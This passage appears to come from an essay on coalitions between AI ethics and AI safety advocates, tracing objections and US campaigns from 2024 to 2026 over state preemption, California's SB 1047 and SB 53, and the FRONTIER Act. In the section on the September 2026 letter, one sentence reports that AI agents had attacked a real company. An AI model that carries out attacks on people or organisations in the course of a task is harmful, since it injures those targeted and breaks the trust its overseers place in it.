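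Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this charge in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, most of which expect or want technology to transform humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They trace the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and think its racism, ableism and sexism survive in them. They say developers harm marginalized people and centralize power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

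A safety advocate can reply that an idea's history does not determine whether it is true, and that she may never have accepted the ideology Gebru and Torres describe. Nobody needs that ideology to fear a disaster within a few years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that confrontation can degenerate into accusing safety's founding figures of malign intent. A survey of safety advocates could show how many accept the ideology.

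But the survey would not remove the objection, which is partly about the effects of signing. A minister who sees respected critics of racial bias next to a safety organization may invite that organization to her next meeting, where it can argue for something the critics oppose. The text of the agreement cannot prevent this. Anti-poverty groups took a smaller risk when they sided with anti-abortion groups on American welfare reform, because anti-abortion groups already had powerful allies in Congress and gained little standing from the alliance. Refusal makes most sense for a group with a good reputation that its partner lacks.

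The harshest critics of the pause letter may also be closer on policy than on anything else. In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific use, but cannot properly test an undefined one such as AGI. They question whether anyone should build AGI. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build it now, because he fears it would kill everyone. All three could in principle support the same ban, but each side would have to accept the other as an ally.

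### Money and the agenda

The Musk Foundation was the largest donor the Future of Life Institute listed for 2021, giving about 3.5 million euros, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. DAIR's reading list on the subject includes a Politico article about a 665 million dollar gift to the institute.

AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) describes the funding objection in more detail. The research and campaign group, which investigates automated decisions, says Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship the foundation funded also placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

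Heinrich had helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, before the fellowship, which weakens the example. Large safety grants also do not show that ethics work lost money, since a donor whose main fear is extinction might never have paid for an audit of hiring software. The objection needs evidence that donors moved money from one field to the other, or that officials listened to whoever could afford to visit them.

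Money can affect a joint policy even if no one changes a grant or misleads an official. In the invented certification scheme, safety advocates could get 50 points by working alone, so they would accept up to 60 of the 100 test-days going to discrimination. Suppose a donor pays for them to run their own testing centre, which raises the value of working alone to 80 points. They will then leave if discrimination gets more than 30 days. Ethics advocates, whose alternative is still worth 55 points, need at least 25. The range that keeps both groups in has shrunk from 25–60 days to 25–30, which rules out only the splits that were better for ethics advocates. The reverse happens if ethics advocates find a rich donor, but most people currently expect the money to be on the safety side.

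The vocabulary can also favour one side. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety broadly enough to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Brian Chen, then policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that her speech still anchored policy to "safe AI". In his view, ethics advocates can get their concerns included and still have to argue for them in somebody else's terms.

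Stix and Maas's method can answer Chen's objection if the groups name each measure after what it requires, such as an audit of hiring software, and do not mention "safety". The method does not remove the funding gap between the groups. A coalition could give each side equal drafting rights and pay for the poorer side's staff, but the richer side would have to agree first.

### The people AI has already harmed

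Gebru and her co-authors also objected to who was taking part. They did not want technology executives to decide the future of AI, or academics either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

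A workshop report by the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society also calls community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much AI safety work. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the objection to poorer countries, arguing that when wealthy parties in the global North put extinction first, they attract investment to the digital economy at the expense of people elsewhere. It cites Kenya, where organized misinformation was already a problem before large language models, as a place where AI's immediate effects matter more.

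This objection affects Stix and Maas more than they seem to have expected. They wrote about cooperation among scholars and hoped policymakers would see those scholars as one epistemic community. If that happened, officials could consult ethics and safety researchers together and feel that they had heard everyone. The biologists at Asilomar achieved something like this. But a person whose benefits an algorithm cut off would still not have been consulted, and neither group can assume that it represents her.

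The proposal can meet the objection if campaigners widen the membership. People can join an incompletely theorized agreement without having a theory, so a union of content moderators can back a rule on working conditions without a view on AGI. But the union has to be involved when the measure is chosen. If researchers invite it only to endorse a finished text, that text will probably address a different subject from the one the union would have picked. Attendance at the first meeting is therefore better evidence of inclusion than the final list of signatories.

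### Reasons that an agreement leaves out

AlgorithmWatch thinks some differences in theory are too important to leave aside. It criticizes the calculation behind the moral priority that Baum described. If 10 quadrillion people may live in the future, a project that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected benefit of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. AlgorithmWatch objects that such probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events, and that this kind of calculation cannot include a right that nobody may trade away. While such calculations dominate, the group says, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

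Stix and Maas could accept all of this, because their method is meant for disagreements that dialogue does not resolve. But the arithmetic can also be used to predict what an ally will do. An ethics advocate wants to know whether her partner would abandon the clause on discrimination in exchange for a slightly stronger clause on dangerous models. If he reasons this way, he would, and she could not tell this from a joint text that omits his reasons. He can answer that breaking promises would lose him allies he needs to prevent a catastrophe, so by his own calculation he should keep his promises, but that argument holds only while he still needs her.

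Groups can remove most of the concealment by publishing their reasons separately, as AlgorithmWatch did in its position paper. The remaining problem is whether they trust their partners. AlgorithmWatch objects to the mathematics that some longtermists attach to concern for future people, but not to the concern itself, so it could presumably work with a safety advocate who does not use that mathematics.

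Some advocates also object to the subjects a coalition would choose. AlgorithmWatch complains that extinction looks like a neutral priority because almost nobody wants it, and that concentrating on it avoids harder democratic questions. Incompletely theorized agreements have the same bias, since a coalition that works only where its members already agree will never get to the questions that divide them. Ethics advocates who think the real issue is who owns and profits from AI may find that the coalition always puts easier subjects first. Stix and Maas can only reply that members remain free to campaign on ownership separately.

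Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the two groups map their disagreements first and then build joint tests, standards or proposals, a method they call critical bridging. They prefer it to "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two fields share meetings and divide the work without discussing how their concerns interact. Coexistence can help the fields build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators, which is much of what Stix and Maas wanted. It can also leave nobody responsible for problems that fall between the fields, and let one group mention the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does.

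Critical bridging would probably expose an unsuitable ally earlier. But it takes time, which groups may not have before a vote, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not claim that it suits every dispute. Their evidence comes from research papers, which can reveal shared problems but not whether critical bridging wins more votes. Groups can sign a narrow text in the week before a vote and map their disagreements over the following year, if they are still interested.

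The proposal reached ethics researchers early. In 2021, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute printed Stix and Maas's own summary of it in *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4*, alongside work on algorithmic audits and facial recognition. The institute evidently thought the idea worth its readers' time, though it and its readers may not have agreed with it.

### Policies that are too weak

Safety advocates who refuse to join often think that a policy acceptable to both sides will be too mild to prevent the worst outcomes. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that the safety agenda helps the ethics agenda more than the reverse. In the commenter's view, halting advanced AI would also prevent many present harms, or at least give people time to deal with them. But someone who thinks the real problem is bias will try to build the same system without bias, and may draw money and talent away from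 research on controlling advanced AI.

A mild rule may be better than none, but it only sometimes leads to a stronger one. Around 1960, some people opposed nuclear tests because fallout was putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth, and others because they wanted to slow the arms race. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except underground ones. This ended most of the fallout from their tests, and public interest in the subject collapsed. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty against all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and is still not in force.

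Governments did better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol they agreed only to halve their use of the main ones over about a decade, but they also arranged regular reviews of the science. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

The test ban satisfied the people who were worried about fallout, so the arms controllers lost their allies. After the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer was still thinning, so everyone kept their original reason to act. A safety advocate considering a joint policy should therefore ask whether it would give ethics advocates everything they wanted. A law that only bans biased hiring software might, and they could then stop campaigning. A law that makes companies report serious failures would keep giving both groups reasons to ask for more. Stix and Maas's method can accommodate this objection, because the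 groups can choose measures like the reporting law and write a review date into them. It can't accommodate the objection of someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks that only a complete halt will do.

### Political attention and partisan labels

Safety advocates also worry about giving scarce attention to a partner's issues, though the limited evidence suggests that they may gain attention by doing so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found that people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. A safety organization that wants public pressure on governments could benefit from allies who talk about subjects the public cares about. But people who join because of their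 children may demand safer chatbots and have no opinion on limits for the most powerful models, as most opponents of nuclear fallout had no opinion on underground tests.

The LessWrong commenter also points out that even if fear of extinction does not reduce concern about present harms, concern about present harms might still reduce fear of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks. Their article concentrates on the first effect, which ethics advocates had complained about.

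Some objections concern partisan labels, whose effect is hard to measure. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* describes supporters of a wider definition, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and argued her case in *Science* in July 2023. It also quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who called mixing extinction with the diversity of generated pictures a "purposeful confusion of terms". A LessWrong post makes the complaint on behalf of safety advocates. Its author thinks that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well", and that the word "safety" is now so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials will not listen until someone explains that the subject is extinction.

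*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the wider definition, on which safety covers any harm from AI and people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. That definition may be right but still politically unwise. It is not clear, though, that ethics advocates caused the hostility to "safety", since an administration that dislikes regulating AI companies has its own reason to dislike the word, whoever uses it. Researchers could learn more by showing legislators' staff the same bill on testing advanced models, with a civil rights group among its sponsors in only some copies.

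Stix and Maas can partly answer the complaint about labels, because a coalition can leave the words "ethics" and "safety" out of a bill. But the coalition can't control what opponents call the bill or hide who supports it. The British government kept funding work on catastrophic risks after it dropped work on bias. A safety advocate who concludes from this that her cause does better alone will not be persuaded by a bill's wording.

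## Joint AI policy campaigns since 2024

In American campaigns since 2024, organizations with very different worries about AI have repeatedly signed the same texts. A safety advocate who expects to do better alone can check that expectation against this record. Most signers on the ethics side are civil rights, consumer, labour and child-protection groups that want to stop harms AI already does, and few are researchers. Participants seem to have reached incompletely theorized agreements without drawing on the theory. Neither Sunstein nor Stix and Maas appears in the June 2025 and September 2026 letters to the Senate, or in the two essays co-written by declared opponents in 2024 and 2025.

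### Blocking a ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Donald Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call this preemption because federal law displaces state law. Demand Progress, which campaigns against corporate power, organized a letter against the clause. More than 140 organizations signed, including Mozilla and unions of teachers, musicians and Alphabet workers, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). One sentence of the letter covered decisions on rents, civil rights violations, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. A tenants' organizer and a biosecurity researcher could therefore both oppose the clause for their own reasons, without agreeing on which danger came first.

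Other opponents of the moratorium gave their own reasons. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 50 civil rights organizations, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, sent a separate letter. StateScoop counted more than 260 state legislators and 40 state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected statements under the title *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and soon published ten more.

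On 30 June more than 130 organizations wrote to the Senate about a revised version that would have lasted five years. Signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the NAACP, Greenpeace USA, several conservative family groups and Data & Society, whose policy director had objected in 2023 to anchoring AI policy in the word "safety". The letter defended the right of states to protect children, artists and consumers, and did not mention catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute could still sign it because the clause threatened state laws on the most powerful models as well as those on deepfakes.

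The Senate voted 99 to 1 the next day to remove the clause. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the clause had been a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that White House advisers had supported it. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated the five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main sponsor, but she then abandoned it, and Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed. State officials also had their own reason to defend state powers, so nobody can tell how much the advocates contributed.

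Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, thought the fight over the moratorium had produced a broader coalition for regulating AI. But in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* she added, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". Ten groups that dislike a ban can all oppose it without discussing anything else. Now suppose somebody proposes a federal rule to replace the state laws, and each group independently has a 70% chance of preferring that rule to what it has now. The chance that all ten prefer it is then less than 3%, compared with 34% for three groups.

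Blocking the federal moratorium on state AI laws also let each group continue its own work. After July 2025, civil rights groups could go on defending Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination while safety advocates worked on a bill in California. The groups had agreed that states should stay free to regulate AI, but they could still disagree about which laws states should pass.

Such an agreement takes little work to renew. In November 2025, Republicans considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes another letter, with more than 250 signers, that reused the sentence about rents and biological weapons almost word for word. Whistleblower groups also objected, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), because insiders had helped bring about state safeguards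 and a ban would threaten both the insiders and the safeguards. Congress left the ban out of the bill. By March 2026, Republicans were hoping for better luck on a third attempt, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

The coalition had less influence where its votes weren't needed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The campaign had saved Colorado's right to regulate AI, but the state then replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that the department and xAI had brought against it. The privacy group EPIC thought the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President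 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### State laws on frontier AI

Supporters of laws on frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models, had to agree on a rule. California tried twice to enact such a law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or comparable damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

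The bill's three sponsors included both safety and ethics advocates. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worked on catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, a youth organization, began by campaigning against replacing cash bail with risk-scoring software. Economic Security Project Action worked on incomes and corporate power, a focus that fit the bill's plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill.

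OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Both politicians used arguments that ethics advocates had made for years, although groups with similar concerns had sponsored the bill.

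Newsom then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), recommended more transparency from developers, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing employees who raise alarms. It omits the vetoed bill's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and yearly audit.

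The coalition had hardly changed. Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 53 too, and the Secure AI Project, another safety organization, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill was different, and so was the reaction of some companies. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53. Junk's study of European lobbying suggests that a diverse coalition should help on an issue as crowded as this one, and perhaps it did. But nearly the same coalition lost in 2024 and won in 2025, so its diversity cannot explain the difference. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 cannot explain it either, because SB 53 also picks out models by size.

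New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The duties to publish and report survived in California and New York, but the stricter duties to prevent harm mostly did not. For a safety advocate, this was a compromise needed to get a law. These laws gave ethics advocates little protection against present harms, apart from what whistleblowers may reveal, so they had to address those harms through other bills.

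People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can support a transparency rule together, because it may produce evidence on the question. Anthropic makes this argument in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, noting that views differ on whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks and that disclosure could help policymakers judge whether further rules are justified. A sceptic can therefore support disclosure, expecting it to reveal nothing alarming. The argument can be sound and still be convenient for Anthropic, which would have to publish a document instead of stopping a release.

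Ethics and safety advocates find it harder to agree on auditing than on publication. In California, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and its early version offered certified companies some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that auditors of AI systems enrol with the state and that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct. A safety advocate may accept legal protection for companies if it gets inspectors into the laboratories, but someone whose client has lost a job to faulty software will see that protection as harmful to the client. Both groups may support "independent audits", but their interests diverge on what auditors examine, who pays them and what a company gains by passing.

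### A federal bargain

After losing twice, the advocates of preemption began to offer concessions. The framework that the White House sent to Congress on 20 March 2026 would have let states apply general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. But under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026). The offer could have split the 2025 coalition. It met some of the child-protection groups' objections but none of the safety advocates', since laws such as SB 53 regulate development.

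Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had opposed earlier bans, made a more substantial offer on 4 June in a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, and violations could cost a million dollars a day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a few listed causes. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

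Safety advocates had lost audits of this kind in California. But some of the laws that would be given up in exchange matter more to others. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, preemption would reach Californian laws that make developers summarize their training data and mark AI-generated content. Artists use the summaries to find out whether a company has taken their work, and the marking requirement is relevant to fake images. A bargain that traded these laws for catastrophic-risk audits would have required one side to give up protections for the other's benefit.

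Both sides rejected the draft, for different reasons. On 18 June more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen, asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Their letter, which Check My Ads also published, again raised biased hiring and deepfakes alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Consumer Federation of America refused to propose amendments and asked Congress to pass bills on privacy, scams and dangerous chatbots instead. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 21 May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its allies in the blocking coalition had already urged Trahan to reject any deal that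 would preempt state AI laws.

The sponsors rewrote the proposal and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. They limited preemption to three subjects that the bill itself covers: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This won over some opponents of the June draft, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology. Its support appears in a press release on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional announcements. In another release there, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the revision "meaningfully better". But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants strong rules on advanced AI, still withheld full support in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The revision won support because neither side still had to accept a loss for the other to gain. It also narrowed the agreement, since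 the bill no longer touched most of what consumer groups cared about.

The groups came closest to a shared federal demand on 16 September 2026, when 20 organizations asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter. The Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the lobbying arm of Demand Progress. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, signed as an individual. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because it asked for too little, so Bourgon's signature is some sign that people close to the strictest safety position will accept a partial measure.

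However, the letter is a poor example of incomplete theorizing. Its signers declared that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They set out the minimum that any law must contain, then listed child safety on chatbots among other matters that "deserve Congress's attention". Consumer groups therefore signed the safety side's reason as well as its policy. They may have come to believe it, since the letter followed a summer in which AI agents had attacked a real company. Or Public Citizen may have cared most about the federal minimum, which protects every state law it supports. The Leadership Conference and the NAACP, which had opposed the 2025 ban, did not sign, and neither did Data & Society. The fall from over 250 signers to 20 does not show how many groups refused, because an organizer who wants a quick letter asks fewer groups.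 But such a fall would be expected if groups find it harder to agree on a positive demand than on an objection.

The letter also left the standards undefined, just as the hypothetical certification scheme did not specify how to divide its test-days. A regulator could comply with the letter's wording without testing for discrimination at all.

The midterm elections in November 2026 changed the bargain again. Democrats won both houses, and on 19 November Trahan proposed that the bill preempt only state laws weaker than its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The September signers had asked for this "floor." *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.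 Uniting advocates therefore weakened agreement between the parties, and Trump can still veto whatever a Democratic Congress passes.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who had signed the June 2025 letter, told a panel in December 2026 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. He still opposed freezing state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This split would give ethics and safety advocates each a legislature that attends to their concerns, but it would also remove most of their reasons to campaign together.

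### Texts by declared opponents

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticized SB 1047, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, supported it. A few weeks after the veto, they proposed four measures together in a *TIME* article, which the Foundation for American Innovation reprinted as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They said that they still disagreed about SB 1047.

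Under their proposal, a company that first observed a major new capability would tell the public, anonymously through a government institute if necessary. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its explanation of why the models will not cause a catastrophe. The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks, and drafting would start from the text of SB 1047.

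The article appeals to readers who fear bad regulation by warning that a misinformed public "could pass clueless laws", and to readers who fear advanced AI by warning that a company could build a system of world-changing power almost entirely in secret. Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed over whether officials should be able to stop a model, and they settled on less regulation. Companies would publish their safety arguments, but no regulator would have to approve them. Kokotajlo could regard this as a first step and Ball as the right place to stop. SB 53 later included versions of two of the measures, the published safety explanations and the whistleblower protections, though that does not show that the article led to their inclusion.

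This agreement was between a safety advocate and Ball, who is a sceptic of regulation rather than an ethics advocate. The other text involved people closer to the groups Stix and Maas had in mind. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had spent years writing about the present harms and failures of AI before they published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slow and gradual effects. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In July 2025 some of these five writers attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when it did not find them. With the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, they instead listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues,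 2025).

One of several shared forecasts was that the world of early 2029 would probably look much like that of 2025, although Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen considered this barely more likely than not. The shared policy proposals include required disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. The authors also agreed that rapid progress made in secret would be dangerous, and that transparency is useful "in a variety of worldviews", even if AI never starts to improve itself.

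This is the clearest recent case of an incompletely theorized agreement, and it shows where such an agreement may fail. All five authors would bar today's AI from running critical systems on its own. But in a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen allow that people might one day hand over important decisions, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain human work. A law barring AI from running critical systems on its own would satisfy all five until a company provided that proof. They also differ on research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other controls will help manage AI's effects even if alignment, the problem of making systems behave as people intend, remains unsolved. The others expect those controls to fail against far more capable systems, so they would have reason to spend much more on alignment.

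The two groups agreed on policy without looking for a compromise between their forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The disagreement differs from the moral ones that Prunkl and Whittlestone described, because events will largely settle it. The groups are working on measurements that could show sooner which future is coming. Stix and Maas's method is least necessary in such a case, since the parties can wait for the answer, but it lets them act in the meantime.

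### Open letters since the pause

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement much shorter than its pause letter. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. A short introduction lists concerns about economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and civil liberties, threats to national security and possible human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

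The institute's new statement was easier for critics of the pause letter to sign because an ethics advocate could support its demand over civil liberties alone. The demand also fits Gebru and Torres's doubts about building AGI, though their criticism that AGI is poorly defined applies to a ban on superintelligence as well. The statement describes superintelligence as a system that significantly outperforms all people at essentially every cognitive task, but it names no test or authority for deciding when a model in training is approaching that level. Without these, the ban works as a general principle, although it is worded as a rule. It also required no company to make immediate changes, which helps explain the breadth of its support.

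In March 2026, the same institute helped bring together an even wider alliance of faith groups, unions, progressive campaigners and conservative media figures, which issued a "pro-human" declaration of principles. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, presents it as a definition of their movement. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration has 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. Bannon and a trade unionist can both oppose concentrated power while meaning quite different things by it. Such a document may help people find allies for a later bill, as its signers seem to have wanted, but it is too general to determine which bill a legislator should write.

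The table sets these cases against Stix and Maas's two conditions.

| Case | Urgency | Intractability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | High, with a vote due within weeks | Yes, but opponents could ignore their disagreement | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Ban proposed for the defence bill, late 2025 | High, for the same reason | As above | Congress left it out, and an executive order followed |
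| SB 1047, 2024 | Disputed | Yes, on how likely catastrophe is | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Moderate | Yes, and disclosure may supply evidence | Became law with weaker duties than sponsors first sought |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Moderate | Probably similar | Became law |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | High after the summer's incidents | Partly, since the main dispute was over which state laws to give up | Sponsors narrowed preemption, and Trahan is revising the bill |
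| September 2026 letter | High, by its signers' account | Signers adopted the safety side's reason | Trahan proposed a federal floor, but no law yet |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | No deadline | Yes, on how fast AI will advance | No direct result, though SB 53 has similar duties |
| Common-ground essay, 2025 | No deadline | For now, since events will decide much of it | A list of shared policies |
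| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Disputed | Yes | No ban |
| Pro-human declaration, 2026 | No particular vote | Yes | Principles only |
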